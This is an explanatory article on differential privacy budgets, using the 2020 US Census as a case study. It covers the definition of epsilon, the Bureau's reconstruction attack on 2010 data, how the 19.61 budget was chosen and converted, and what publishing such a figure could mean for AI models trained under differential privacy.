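# Publishing a privacy budget with a released AI model: lessons from the 2020 US Census

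## What a privacy budget is and what it promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing results computed from records about people. It limits how much any one record can change the results, and is usually met by adding random noise. The privacy budget, a number written ε (epsilon), sets this limit. A smaller ε means each record can affect the results less, but the results are noisier. Mathematics determines what a given ε guarantees, but someone has to choose the value. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) call ε "a parameter chosen by policy" in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition.

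The US Census Bureau chose a privacy budget, or epsilon (ε), for the 2020 Census and published it. The redistricting file of August 2021, which states use to draw electoral districts, was the first such file to carry a formal privacy guarantee, as Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) note in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. The Bureau's ε was 19.61, which *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) describes as high enough to raise doubts about the protection. Developers can train AI models under the same standard. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model trained this way, with an ε of 2. Whether an AI developer could usefully publish its epsilon, as the Bureau did, depends first on what publishing the number commits the developer to.

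### The definition

Write M for the procedure that produces the release, D for the dataset, D′ for a neighbouring dataset, which differs from D in a single record, and S for any set of possible outputs. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

When δ (delta) is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with its neighbour. This limit applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The data are fixed, so all the randomness in the formula comes from the noise. An ε of zero would make the output independent of the data, and so useless.

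Differential privacy is a property of the procedure used to produce a table, so nobody can tell from the published table alone whether the procedure was differentially private. For the 2010 Census, the Bureau swapped records between households and kept the swap rate confidential. Differential privacy does not depend on such secrecy. Kifer and colleagues, most of them at the Bureau, assume an attacker who has the source code and may know every record but one. The guarantee already accounts for anything such an attacker could learn from a published ε.

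The meaning of ε depends on which definition of neighbour is chosen. Under one convention, neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one record, and under another, replacement, they differ in the contents of one record. The Bureau uses replacement because it had published the exact national total of 331,449,281 and so could hide a record's contents but not its existence. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure's ε may be up to twice as large under replacement as under the first convention.

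The term "record" also needs a definition. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses "privacy unit" for whatever a single record represents. The unit is often one person or one person's data for one day; for a language model, it may be a stretch of text. Smaller units give weaker guarantees, so if a system has an ε of 1 per person per day, someone who contributes thirty days of data is only guaranteed an ε of 30 for the month.

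### A block of twelve people

Suppose a census block has 12 residents, 5 of them aged 65 or over, and the agency wants to publish the count of older residents. Replacing one resident's record can change that count by at most 1. Dwork and colleagues call this maximum the sensitivity. They proved that adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero with exponential tails on either side) satisfies ε-differential privacy if the distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count, the average size of the error is then 1/ε, which is two people at ε = 0.5 and half a person at ε = 2. This error doesn't depend on the population of the area, so an error of two people that is serious in a count of 5 is negligible in a county with 50,000 older residents.

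Suppose an attacker knows the ages of eleven residents, four of them 65 or over, and wants to learn about the twelfth, Jessie, who is also 65 or over. The attacker knows only that the true count is 4 or 5. A published count of 5 or more is e^ε times as likely if the true count is 5 as if it is 4, so it raises the attacker's odds that Jessie is 65 or over by that factor. A published count of 4.5 leaves the odds unchanged. A published count of 4 or less lowers them by the same factor, which misleads the attacker. The published count is 5 or more half the time at either budget, but it is 4 or less 30% of the time at ε = 0.5 and only 7% of the time at ε = 2.

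| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the count | 2 people | 0.5 people |
| Chance that rounding recovers the true count | 22% | 63% |
| Largest change in the attacker's odds | × 1.6 | × 7.4 |
| A belief of 50% can rise to | 62% | 88% |
| A belief of 10% can rise to | 15% | 45% |

A survey method from 1965 for asking embarrassing questions falls between these two values. In its usual form, the respondent tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and answers according to a second toss on tails. The recorded answer is true three times in four, which Cyffers (2025) translates into an ε of log 3, or about 1.1, in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*.

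Kazan and colleagues show that ε limits the absolute change in an attacker's belief, as well as the factor by which the odds can change. Whatever the attacker believed beforehand, the belief can move by at most 12 percentage points at ε = 0.5 and 46 at ε = 2. Some critics object that a factor on the odds is the wrong thing to limit, because people may care a great deal about a small rise in a risk that is already high, yet not care about a large relative rise in a tiny one. The absolute cap seems to me to answer this objection for small budgets, but it is already wide at ε = 2.

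Groups get less protection than individuals. If four of the twelve residents are a family who share a secret, an attacker can look for the combined effect of their four records, so a privacy budget of 0.5 for each person becomes 2 for the family.

### Composition and post-processing

An agency rarely publishes only one number. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, imagine an employer who may ask the company's health insurer how many employees have claimed for some condition. The answer was 416 yesterday and is 417 today, after one person joined the firm. Either number is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the new employee has claimed for the condition. If the insurer adds noise and answers 420 and then 415, the difference reveals very little. But an employer who could repeat the question indefinitely would average the noise away.

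Under the rule of composition, the combined ε of several releases from the same data is at most the sum of their separate values, even when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Sixteen answers about the block of twelve, each at ε = 0.5, have a combined ε of up to 8. Averaging them is only about as accurate as giving one answer at ε = 2, so asking sixteen times is an inefficient use of that total. This is why people speak of a budget. The agency sets a total and divides it among its tables, and giving one table a larger share makes it more accurate and the rest less so. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, state as a law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy", whatever technique the data holder uses.

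Post-processing, by contrast, uses none of the privacy budget. If noise turns a count of 1 into −1.3, the agency can replace that with 0 before publication. The ε stays the same because the correction uses only the noisy number, not the records. Nothing an outsider does with the published count changes ε either, whatever computing power or other data they have.

### Gaussian noise and δ

Laplace noise must be much larger when one person can appear in many statistics. In *The magic of Gaussian noise*, Desfontaines gives the example of counting the patients who visited each of 50 kinds of specialist, where one patient might appear in all 50 counts. To keep the total ε at 1, each count gets a fiftieth of the budget, so its Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 71. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, grows only with the square root of the number of counts, so a standard deviation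 of about 26 is enough. For a single count, Laplace noise is better, with a standard deviation of 1.4 compared with 3.7 for Gaussian noise.

Gaussian noise requires a nonzero δ. Far out in the tail of a bell curve, an output can be a million times more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality on its own. Such outputs almost never occur, and adding a small δ (10⁻⁵ in the specialist example) allows for them.

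δ bounds the probability of an output that reveals a person's record with certainty. People often read it as the probability that the ε limit fails, which Kifer and colleagues point out is wrong. A procedure that published the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of people. Gaussian noise never reveals a record with certainty, and for it δ is closer to an accounting term in the privacy calculation.

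### The attacker's hit rate

Statisticians have another way to read the guarantee, which needs no assumption about what the attacker believed beforehand. Treat the attack as a test. The attacker looks at the output and declares either that Jessie is 65 or over or that she is not. A false alarm is a wrong "yes" and a hit is a right one. At a false-alarm rate of α, and with δ at zero, the hit rate of any test whatever is at most the smaller of

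e^ε α and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α)

If the attacker's false alarm rate is 5%, the detection rate can be at most 8% at ε = 0.5 and 37% at ε = 2. In the block of twelve, the attacker can reach these limits by answering "yes" only when the published count exceeds 8.6 at ε = 0.5 or 5.15 at ε = 2. An attacker who ignored the release and guessed at random, with the same false alarm rate, would have a detection rate of 5%. For an AI model, the equivalent attack is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

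Two other scales express the same kind of guarantee, and both suit Gaussian noise better than ε does. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) introduced one of them, μ (mu), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. A procedure has a budget of μ if the attacker's task is at least as hard as deciding whether a single draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Dong, Roth and Su consider a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically not private, since at 3 an attacker can hold false alarms and misses to about 7% each.

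The 2020 Census used the scale ρ (rho), which Bun and Steinke (2016) defined in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. A budget of ρ requires the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, to be at most ρ times its order, for every order above 1. For a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, ρ is the average privacy loss, 1/(2σ²), where the privacy loss is the logarithm of the factor by which an output shifts the odds. On the other scale, μ is 1/σ, so μ² = 2ρ. Across releases, values of ρ add, while values of μ combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. One count with noise of standard deviation 1 has ρ = 0.5 and μ = 1, so four such counts together have ρ = 2 and μ = 2.

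The ε that corresponds to a given ρ depends on the choice of δ. Bun and Steinke's formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives that single count an ε of 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 7.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, although the noise is the same. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give a case in which a procedure with ε = 8 is more private in every respect than one with ε = 6, because the two ε values are calculated at different values of δ.

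The conversion also loses information. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the noise on that count limits the attacker's hit rate to 26%. Someone who knew only the converted pair, ε = 7.3 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, could conclude only that the hit rate is at most 99.9%. Readers therefore can't tell from a large published ε alone whether the protection is weak or is decent but badly summarised.

### What the guarantee leaves out

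Differential privacy limits what an attacker learns because Jessie's record was in the data, but not what the attacker learns about Jessie from other people's records. Dwork and Roth use the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads it may raise a smoker's premiums, which leaves the smoker worse off, but the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion if the smoker hadn't taken part. Kifer and colleagues use a cancer study that ended in 1972. Its findings support an unwelcome inference about any heavy smoker born since then, even though none of them could have been in the data.

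This exclusion is deliberate, because a method that blocked every inference about individuals would also block the general facts that people collect statistics to learn. But the exclusion leaves a gap between the guarantee and what many people mean by privacy. Cyffers, who defends differential privacy, accepts that people may feel violated when a language model repeats something already public in a setting where they did not expect it, and that no single number can capture such expectations.

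The gap is wider when other people's records mention Jessie by name. If three neighbours describe her illness in their answers, her own record adds little, and a guarantee that covers one record at a time does not hide what all three have said. Census forms leave little room for people to describe others in this way, but the emails, forum posts and news stories that developers use to train language models contain many such descriptions.

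## How the Census Bureau chose the 2020 budget

Title 13 of the US Code, the law that governs the census, forbids the Census Bureau to disclose any respondent's answers or to publish anything from which a reader could identify one person's answers. Employees swear a lifelong oath to obey it and can be fined or imprisoned for breaking it. The 2020 records stay confidential until the National Archives releases them in April 2092. But Congress also requires the Bureau to give the states population counts for redistricting, and the states build districts from census blocks, which averaged 29 residents in 2010. Title 13 sets no numerical limit on how much a reader may learn about a resident from these counts, so the Bureau had to choose one.

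### The attack on the 2010 data

In 2010, the Bureau swapped records only between households with the same number of people and the same number of adults, so those two counts stayed exact in every block. It then published about 150 billion statistics. Its staff later tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual answers from the published tables. Philip Leclerc of the Bureau describes the test in the National Academies' *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* (2020).

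In the first stage, reconstruction, the team took roughly a dozen published tables and had a computer find a set of individual records consistent with every number in them. Leclerc compared this to solving a giant Sudoku. This produced 308,745,538 records, one for each person counted, giving block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. All five items were correct for 46% of the population, or 71% if an age off by one year counted as correct.

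The reconstructed records had no names, so in the second stage the team linked them to commercial databases that listed names, addresses, sex and age. An attacker who finds a match on block, sex and age can learn the person's race and ethnicity, which the commercial files lacked, from the reconstructed record. The team found 138 million such matches. It then checked them against the confidential census records, which no outsider could do, and found that 52 million were correct, or 38% of the matches and 17% of the population.

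The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with random guessing. Many blocks have several people of similar age, and one racial group often dominates, so an attacker who guessed at random would also match some records. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated this guessing and concluded that chance could account for most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

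The Bureau accepts that some of its confirmed matches could have been guessed without the person's own census record. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), its handbook for data users, gives the example of a man known to live in Montana, where 89.4% of respondents reported that they were white and of no other race. Anyone can guess his race with some confidence, whether or not he filled in the form. But the Bureau argues that guessing by chance works less well in small blocks, while the attack worked better there, with 72% of matches correct. The attack could not have found the only resident of a block without that person's own census record.

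Abowd and Hawes (2023), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, make a more direct comparison. John Abowd was the Bureau's associate director for research, so this is an insider's defence. They looked at people who were the only ones of their sex and age group in their block, and compared the attack with guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity. That guess is always wrong for people outside the most common group, but the attack was right for 89% of those it matched. Guessing at random in proportion to the block's racial mix would be right for them at most half the time, because a group that is not the most common cannot make up more than half the block.

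Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the matches in this group, but the comparison does not justify the headline figure of 17%. The attack correctly identified only 12% of the group when it used commercial data, and neither the handbook nor the article contains an estimate of how many of the 52 million matches guessing would have produced. The 12% also depends heavily on the quality of the commercial files. When the team used the confidential census file as a stand-in for a near-perfect outside database, the attack identified 70% of the same group.

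The Bureau decided to change its method before most of this argument took place. Its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee saw the results of the reconstruction stage in 2017 and concluded that swapping protected people far less than it was meant to. Staff developed the matching stage over the following years. The committee considered suppressing tables for small areas, swapping many more households, and using differential privacy. Suppression would have removed much of the block data that states use for redistricting. Abowd and Hawes report a later trial of the other two methods on 2010 records, in which the attacker again had the confidential file. The attack correctly identified 75.5% of people in the original 2010 tables, 46.6% after heavier swapping and 27.4% under differential privacy. Differential privacy also gave more accurate counts than heavier swapping.

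### The TopDown algorithm

The simplest way to protect a census with differential privacy would be to add noise to each block's counts and sum the blocks to get everything larger. Independent errors grow with the square root of the number of blocks, so a county of 2,500 blocks would have a typical error 50 times that of a single block. The Bureau wanted large areas to be more accurate in relative terms than small ones and wanted to control the error at each level directly. It therefore wrote the TopDown algorithm, which measures every level separately and works downwards:

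1. The software turns the confidential records into a table of counts for each area. The table has a cell for every combination of 63 race categories, Hispanic origin or not, adult or child, and eight kinds of residence, which makes 2,016 cells.
2. At each level, from the nation down to the block, it puts a set of queries to these tables, such as total population or race by Hispanic origin. It adds noise to every answer, in an amount set by the query's share of the budget, from a version of the bell curve that yields only whole numbers.
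3. It finds the national table of non-negative whole numbers that best fits the noisy national answers.
4. It divides that table among the states, keeping as close as it can to each state's noisy answers while making the states add up to the nation. It then does the same for counties, census tracts, groups of blocks and finally blocks.
5. It writes out the block tables as a list of artificial person records, and the Bureau's ordinary software tabulates those for publication.

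The handbook illustrates the adjustment with five imaginary blocks that form one block group. Each cell below shows the true, noisy and published counts, in that order.

| Block | Under 18 | 18 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 → 25 → 27 | 75 → 71 → 71 | 100 → 102 → 98 |
| 2 | 20 → 17 → 19 | 70 → 72 → 72 | 90 → 93 → 91 |
| 3 | 10 → 12 → 12 | 40 → 37 → 37 | 50 → 48 → 49 |
| 4 | 1 → −1 → 0 | 9 → 10 → 11 | 10 → 11 → 11 |
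| 5 | 1 → 1 → 1 | 2 → 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 → 5 |

The noisy counts give block 4 minus one child and block 5 four adults in a population of three. The noisy block totals also add up to 257, but the algorithm has already set the block group's total at 254. The published figures fix all three problems but move some counts further from the truth. For example, block 5's total had no noise at all, but its published value is two people too high.

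Apart from its use of a few exact counts, the adjustment is post-processing and uses none of the privacy budget, but it introduces bias. The noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, whereas the adjustment can only raise negative counts. Since the totals must still add up, small populations tend to gain people and large ones tend to lose them. The Bureau reduced this effect by setting each area's total population before its residents' characteristics.

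The budget's size matters less to a user than how the Bureau divided it. The division for the published data on persons is shown below, where an "optimised block group" is a set of blocks that the Bureau regrouped, for the calculation only, to follow the boundaries of towns and cities more closely.

| Level | Share of the persons budget | Query with the largest share at that level |
|---|---|---|
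| Nation | 2.5% | All 2,016 cells (78%) |
| State | 35.1% | Total population (92%) |
| County | 10.9% | Total population (76%) |
| Tract | 16.8% | Race by Hispanic origin (47%) |
| Optimised block group | 30.6% | Total population (42%) |
| Block | 4.0% | All 2,016 cells (96%) |

The state row looks odd because the Bureau published each state's total population exactly. It used the privacy budget in that row for the split between American Indian and Alaska Native areas and the rest of the state, after tribal organisations complained about errors in their counts. The Bureau gave a large share to race by Hispanic origin in tracts to meet the needs of voting-rights enforcement.

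JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the system and criticised one part of this division. JASON's *Consistency and Privacy for the 2020 Census* (2022) calculates that over 21% of the persons budget went to the query for all 2,016 cells, which corresponds to no published table. The Bureau needed this query mainly because its existing production software could accept only person records. JASON found this use of the budget hard to justify, since the Bureau could have saved that share or used it to make the published tables more accurate.

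### Counts published without noise

Three sets of counts in the redistricting data are invariants, which the Bureau published exactly as it had recorded them:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico;
- the number of housing units in each block;
- the number of occupied group quarters in each block, by type. The seven types include prisons, nursing homes, student housing and military quarters.

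State totals decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. After the 2020 count, Minnesota won the last seat ahead of New York by a margin of 26 people, so even a little noise could have changed the result. The Bureau kept the other two counts exact for operational reasons. Otherwise, the algorithm might have put students in a block with no dormitory.

An invariant is equivalent to a count with an infinite budget, so the published ε doesn't limit what an attacker can infer from it. For this reason the Bureau kept the list of invariants short, giving up the exact block totals and adult counts of earlier censuses. If an attacker knows that a block has exactly seven residents, every reconstruction will correctly place seven records in that block, but if the published total is only near seven, the attacker can't be sure that a given record belongs there.

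### From 4.5 to 19.61

The same committee that had abandoned swapping also set the budget. Its members are all senior career executives, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase* makes clear, so neither politicians nor outside statisticians had a vote. ("DAS" stands for disclosure avoidance system.)

An early trial in Providence, Rhode Island, in 2018 used an ε of only 0.25. In September 2019 the committee looked at results for Virginia at nine values from 0.01 to 16. At 0.01, the results showed some counties with half their population and others with triple, and a Bureau demographer joked that in Winchester "basically everyone is 46 and female". At an ε of 1, the errors in county populations were no more than 10%. The committee also saw how the simulated attack performed when repeated on data protected by the new system.

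The U.S. Census Bureau chose an ε of 6.0 for the first demonstration file, a version of the 2010 census that users could compare with the original. Its memorandum on that decision, *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019), also contains the closest thing to a rule for choosing the budget, which was to aim for the lowest ε that would "support the legitimate needs of our users".

| Version | Persons | Housing units | Total ε |
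|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration file, October 2019 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Three demonstration files, 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Demonstration file, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Published data, decided June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau later gave the budget of all four early files as 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing, although the memorandum assigns 2.0 to housing in the first. It kept the budget roughly constant across these files so that any gain in accuracy would come from changes in the algorithm. Users therefore spent more than a year judging data that were much noisier than the Bureau expected to publish. The Bureau then made over 600 full-scale runs on 2010 records with different settings, and announced the new budget figures in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021).

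The accuracy target came from redistricting law. Courts that hear claims under the Voting Rights Act ask whether a minority group is large enough to form a majority in a district, so each group's share of the population matters as well as the total. Nobody can draw the new districts until the data are out, so the Bureau had to tune the system on areas that already existed, such as counties, towns and block groups. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes the target. In any area with 500 or more people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the recorded share at least 95% of the time.

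The Bureau invited comments on the April file and listed several kinds of complaint when it announced the final budget in *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021). Counts for tribal areas had become less accurate than in the previous version. Errors differed between large and small places, and between racially mixed and uniform ones. Users also wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, on towns and tracts, and on how many homes were occupied.

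The Bureau dealt with the first two complaints by regrouping areas and changing the adjustment step, neither of which required a larger budget. For the others, it mostly increased the privacy budget. Most of the increase went to total population and to race by ethnicity, for block groups and larger areas. The Bureau refused outright some users' request for almost perfect accuracy for individual blocks, saying this would leave it without a working system of privacy protection.

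The National Advisory Committee (2021), which advises the Bureau on racial and ethnic populations, objected that the Bureau had concentrated on redistricting and overlooked other uses of the same data, including funding decisions. An error that is negligible in a legislative district can have "dire consequences" for a small tribal community, and the 5-point target did not apply to places with fewer than 500 people.

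### Accuracy needs or tolerable risk

Much of the record suggests that the Bureau worked out how accurate the data had to be and accepted whatever ε resulted, without first deciding how much risk to respondents was tolerable. The goal in the 2019 memorandum was to minimise ε while treating users' needs as fixed. The Bureau used the 600 runs to search for the budget that would meet accuracy targets. JASON, which praised the openness of the process, called the successive increases in the budget a natural result of users' complaints. There was no corresponding target for privacy. Neither the memorandum nor the June 2021 announcement contains a maximum re-identification rate, or a reason why 19.61 was acceptable and some higher figure would not have been.

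The published budget cannot be derived from the published accuracy target. In April 2021 the Bureau stated that an ε of 12.2 fully satisfied its accuracy criteria for redistricting, but two months later it chose 19.61. It increased the budget in response to requests for which it had published no threshold, so an outsider cannot work out from the target why it stopped at 19.61.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* (2021), the Bureau tuned the system against the original 2010 records, while outsiders could compare its output only with the swapped tables. In the comparison with the swapped tables, the Bureau found that the April settings met the 5-point standard for block groups of 550 to 599 people, slightly above the intended threshold of 500, and the final settings met it for those of 450 to 499.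 Anyone working from public data could therefore conclude that block groups needed some of the increase. But for towns and similar places, the April settings already met the standard at 350 to 399 people, and the final settings met it at 200 to 249, well below what the target required.

Risk played some part in the choice. The committee agreed to consider how each budget would affect the guarantee to respondents, and the Bureau's refusal to make block data nearly exact shows that it considered some requests too great a risk to privacy. Blocks, where people are easiest to identify, received only 4% of the persons budget. However, there was little evidence about risk at the relevant values of ε. When the Bureau repeated its attack in 2019, the rate of correct re-identification was 8.2% at an ε of 16, compared with 17% for the original tables. The rate levelled off at about 9% as ε rose further,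 so most of the fall from 17% seems to have come from something other than the size of the budget. The final total was also above the range tested, though the comparison is loose because the Bureau had since changed both the algorithm and the kind of noise. JASON judged that, at the final budget, the formal guarantee assured respondents of little uncertainty in the worst case.

Abowd had himself proposed another way to choose in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, a 2019 paper with the economist Ian Schmutte. They started from the premise that an agency using efficient methods on a given set of records can increase accuracy only by reducing privacy, and vice versa. Mathematics can describe the available combinations, but choosing one requires knowing how much people value accuracy and privacy. The best choice is the point at which a little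 more privacy is worth exactly as much to them as the accuracy lost to get it. Because everyone shares the benefits of good statistics and everyone in the data shares the loss of privacy, the relevant values are those of the whole society.

Under the committee's rule, "the lowest ε that meets legitimate needs", officials must meet any need they accept as legitimate, however much privacy is lost. Abowd and Schmutte would instead have them ask whether meeting each need was worth the loss of privacy. The refusal over block data is the clearest case where the Bureau appears to have reasoned this way.

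The Bureau also gathered more specific information about accuracy than about privacy. Between July 2018 and August 2021 it received more than 1,200 public comments, and state demographers and tribal governments could identify problems in particular tables. The Bureau consulted privacy advocates too, and its surveys had found that worries about confidentiality make some people reluctant to respond. But it published no estimate of how much accuracy respondents would give up for a lower ε, which Abowd and Schmutte's method also requires. Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that such values are hard to measure. When only data users can make specific complaints, a process that responds to those complaints will tend to raise the budget.

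### What the Bureau published

For all these gaps, outsiders can criticise the choice in such detail only because the Bureau published so much about it:

- **Allocation tables.** These give the budget in ρ, the value of δ used for conversion to ε, and the share that went to every query at every level.
- **Source code.** The Bureau released the production version of the algorithm. It withheld only the random noise that the software actually drew.
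- **Demonstration files.** These are 2010 records run through successive versions of the system, including one with the final settings, together with measures of their accuracy.
- **Explanations.** The Bureau issued memoranda on the main decisions, a series of newsletters and the handbook for users.

Anyone can calculate the noise from the allocation tables. For example, the query for race by Hispanic origin in a census tract received a share of the persons budget equal to a ρ of about 0.20. Replacing one person's record can change two of the counts by one each, so the variance of the noise is 1/ρ, or about 5. Each of these counts therefore had noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 people before adjustment. Users of the 2010 census could not do this calculation because the swap rate was secret.

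That secrecy also limited what people could learn from the demonstration files. When a demonstration file differed from the published 2010 tables on race, part of the difference came from the old swapping and part from the new noise, and only the Bureau could separate them. Total and adult populations did not have this problem, because swapping had left them exact in every block.

The timing of the Bureau's releases was less helpful than their content. Users could comment on the April settings, but the final ones were new to them. The Bureau released accuracy figures for the final settings only after users asked for a way to judge the decision. The figures came out on the day of a webinar that the Bureau advertised in its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics; July 1 Webinar* (2021). It scheduled the code and the last demonstration file for September, a month after the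 redistricting data.

The published budget also covered only that first set of data. The Bureau sometimes called it "global". JASON considered this potentially misleading because later tables on age and households would draw on the same records and add to the privacy loss. When JASON reported in January 2022, the Bureau had not yet set a limit for the whole census.

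## What the published figure of 19.61 means

The U.S. Census Bureau announced its choice as a single ε of 19.61. Its bulletin to data users split that total between persons and housing units but left out ρ and δ, so most readers could only interpret that number on its own. Under that interpretation, one release could multiply an attacker's odds by e^19.61, or about 330 million. An attacker who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion about Jessie could end up 99.7% sure of it.

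A much cruder procedure would also satisfy differential privacy at an ε of 19.61. Suppose the Bureau had asked everyone a yes-or-no question, reversed each answer with a probability of one in 330 million, and published each person's name and the resulting answer. In a population of 331 million, about one published answer would be wrong.

Steven Ruggles, the demographer who had disputed the Bureau's attack on the 2010 data, objected on the day of the announcement in June 2021. He had criticised earlier versions as inaccurate. News Center Maine reported that he now thought the budget was too high to protect privacy much, and that he said the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless". Terada and colleagues cite later papers by Mueller and Santos-Lozada (2022) and by Kenny and colleagues (2023) that raised similar doubts. Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's acting director,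 defended the settings as the best balance between detailed statistics and the legal duty of confidentiality.

Ruggles was right about what an ε of 19.61 guarantees on its own. But the Bureau set its noise using a budget in ρ, which gives a stronger guarantee than 19.61 conveys.

### How the Bureau arrived at the number

The Bureau's technical paper, *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), gives the budget as a ρ of 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing units, for a total of 2.63. Terada and colleagues took the exact fractions from the Bureau's certificates and the conversion formula from its source code, then recalculated ε at the Bureau's δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

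| | Persons | Housing units | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget in ρ | 2.556 | 0.075 | 2.631 |
| Converted to ε | 17.14 | 2.47 | 17.44 |
| Announced as ε | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau's budget allocation document contains the figure of 17.44. The 19.61 in the press release is the sum of the two separate conversions, each rounded before they were added. The unrounded values add up to 19.62.

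The rule of composition allows ε values to be added, although the δ values should then be added too, which makes the total 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But with Gaussian noise, adding ε values gives a looser bound than necessary, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ and a small ρ therefore converts to a disproportionately large ε. Housing units account for less than 3% of the total ρ but 13% of the 19.61. When the two ρ values are added before conversion to ε, housing raises ε by only 0.3.

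Expert readers also misinterpreted this figure. JASON described 19.61 as the conversion of the whole 2.63. The Bureau's paper on the algorithm names Bun and Steinke's conversion, which would have given 18.20, but the code uses a tighter formula by Canonne, Kamath and Steinke.

But correcting 19.61 to 17.44 does little to help the reader, because 17.44, taken at face value, still lets the attacker's odds grow by a factor of about 37 million. Most of the misunderstanding comes from the conversion itself.

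### The attacker's hit rate at 1% false alarms

The attacker again has to decide from the published data which of two records is Jessie's, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. Guessing would give a hit rate of 1%. The limit on the hit rate depends heavily on how the Bureau's noise is described, even though the noise itself was the same.

JASON calculated a limit of 99.9999997% from the published pair, ε = 19.61 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Because a single pair understates the protection, it also searched the other pairs that follow from a ρ of 2.63, and the lowest limit it found was 99.7%.

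That search also depends on the conversion formula. Bun and Steinke's formula reproduces the 99.7%, at an ε of about 4.4 and a δ of about 0.74. The tighter formula in the Bureau's code lowers the limit to about 76%.

It is better to use ρ directly than to convert it to ε. The attacker's yes-or-no answer is post-processing, so the limit that ρ places on the Rényi divergence applies to that answer too. With a false alarm rate of 1%, any hit rate above 70% would break the limit at some order of the divergence. Kifer and colleagues derived the 70% figure this way in 2022, and Terada and colleagues confirmed it.

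The 70% limit holds for every procedure with a ρ of 2.63, including one designed to expose Jessie. Ordinary Gaussian noise with the same ρ has a μ of 2.29 and limits the hit rate to 49%. To check whether the Bureau's whole-number version behaves the same way, Kifer and colleagues simulated a million sets of noisy counts with one record for Jessie and a million with another, then applied the best possible test for telling them apart. The hit rate was again 49%. A simulation cannot prove a limit, but the simulated and Gaussian hit rates also matched to the nearest percentage point at false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%.

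A hit rate of 49% is a substantial privacy risk. A "yes" from this test multiplies the attacker's odds by 49, so an attacker who was 10% confident becomes 84% confident. On the scale proposed by Dong, Roth and Su, a μ of 2.29 lies between borderline and basically not private. Ruggles's conclusion that the guarantee was weak therefore still has some support after the correction, but his evidence, the size of ε, greatly exaggerated the weakness.

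### Why the conversion loses so much

With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Here the mean is 2.63 and the standard deviation is 2.29. These figures assume the worst case, in which two records differ in every respect. Even then, half of all releases would shift the odds towards the true record by a factor of less than 14.

An ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ has to cover almost the entire distribution of privacy loss. The correct conversion, 17.44, is about 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the published 19.61 is 7.4 above it. A loss as large as 19.61 would occur about once in 15 trillion releases, so the actual loss in the August 2021 release was almost certainly smaller.

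Someone who has only the published pair of ε and δ cannot rule out a procedure whose privacy loss is close to 19.61 every time, such as the nationwide list with one wrong answer. Kifer and colleagues compare relying on one pair to studying an elephant through a single hair on its tail. The complete curve of ε against δ is harder to announce than one number, but it would preserve most of the information that a single pair leaves out.

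The pair alone also allows a small chance that the release identifies Jessie's record with certainty. A guarantee in ρ rules out that possibility.

### An equivalent ε

Terada and colleagues propose a different translation. They take the limit on the hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate and find the ε that would give the same limit if δ were zero. They call this the operationally equivalent ε.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate allowed by ρ | Equivalent ε | Hit rate with Gaussian noise | Equivalent ε |
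|---|---|---|---|---|
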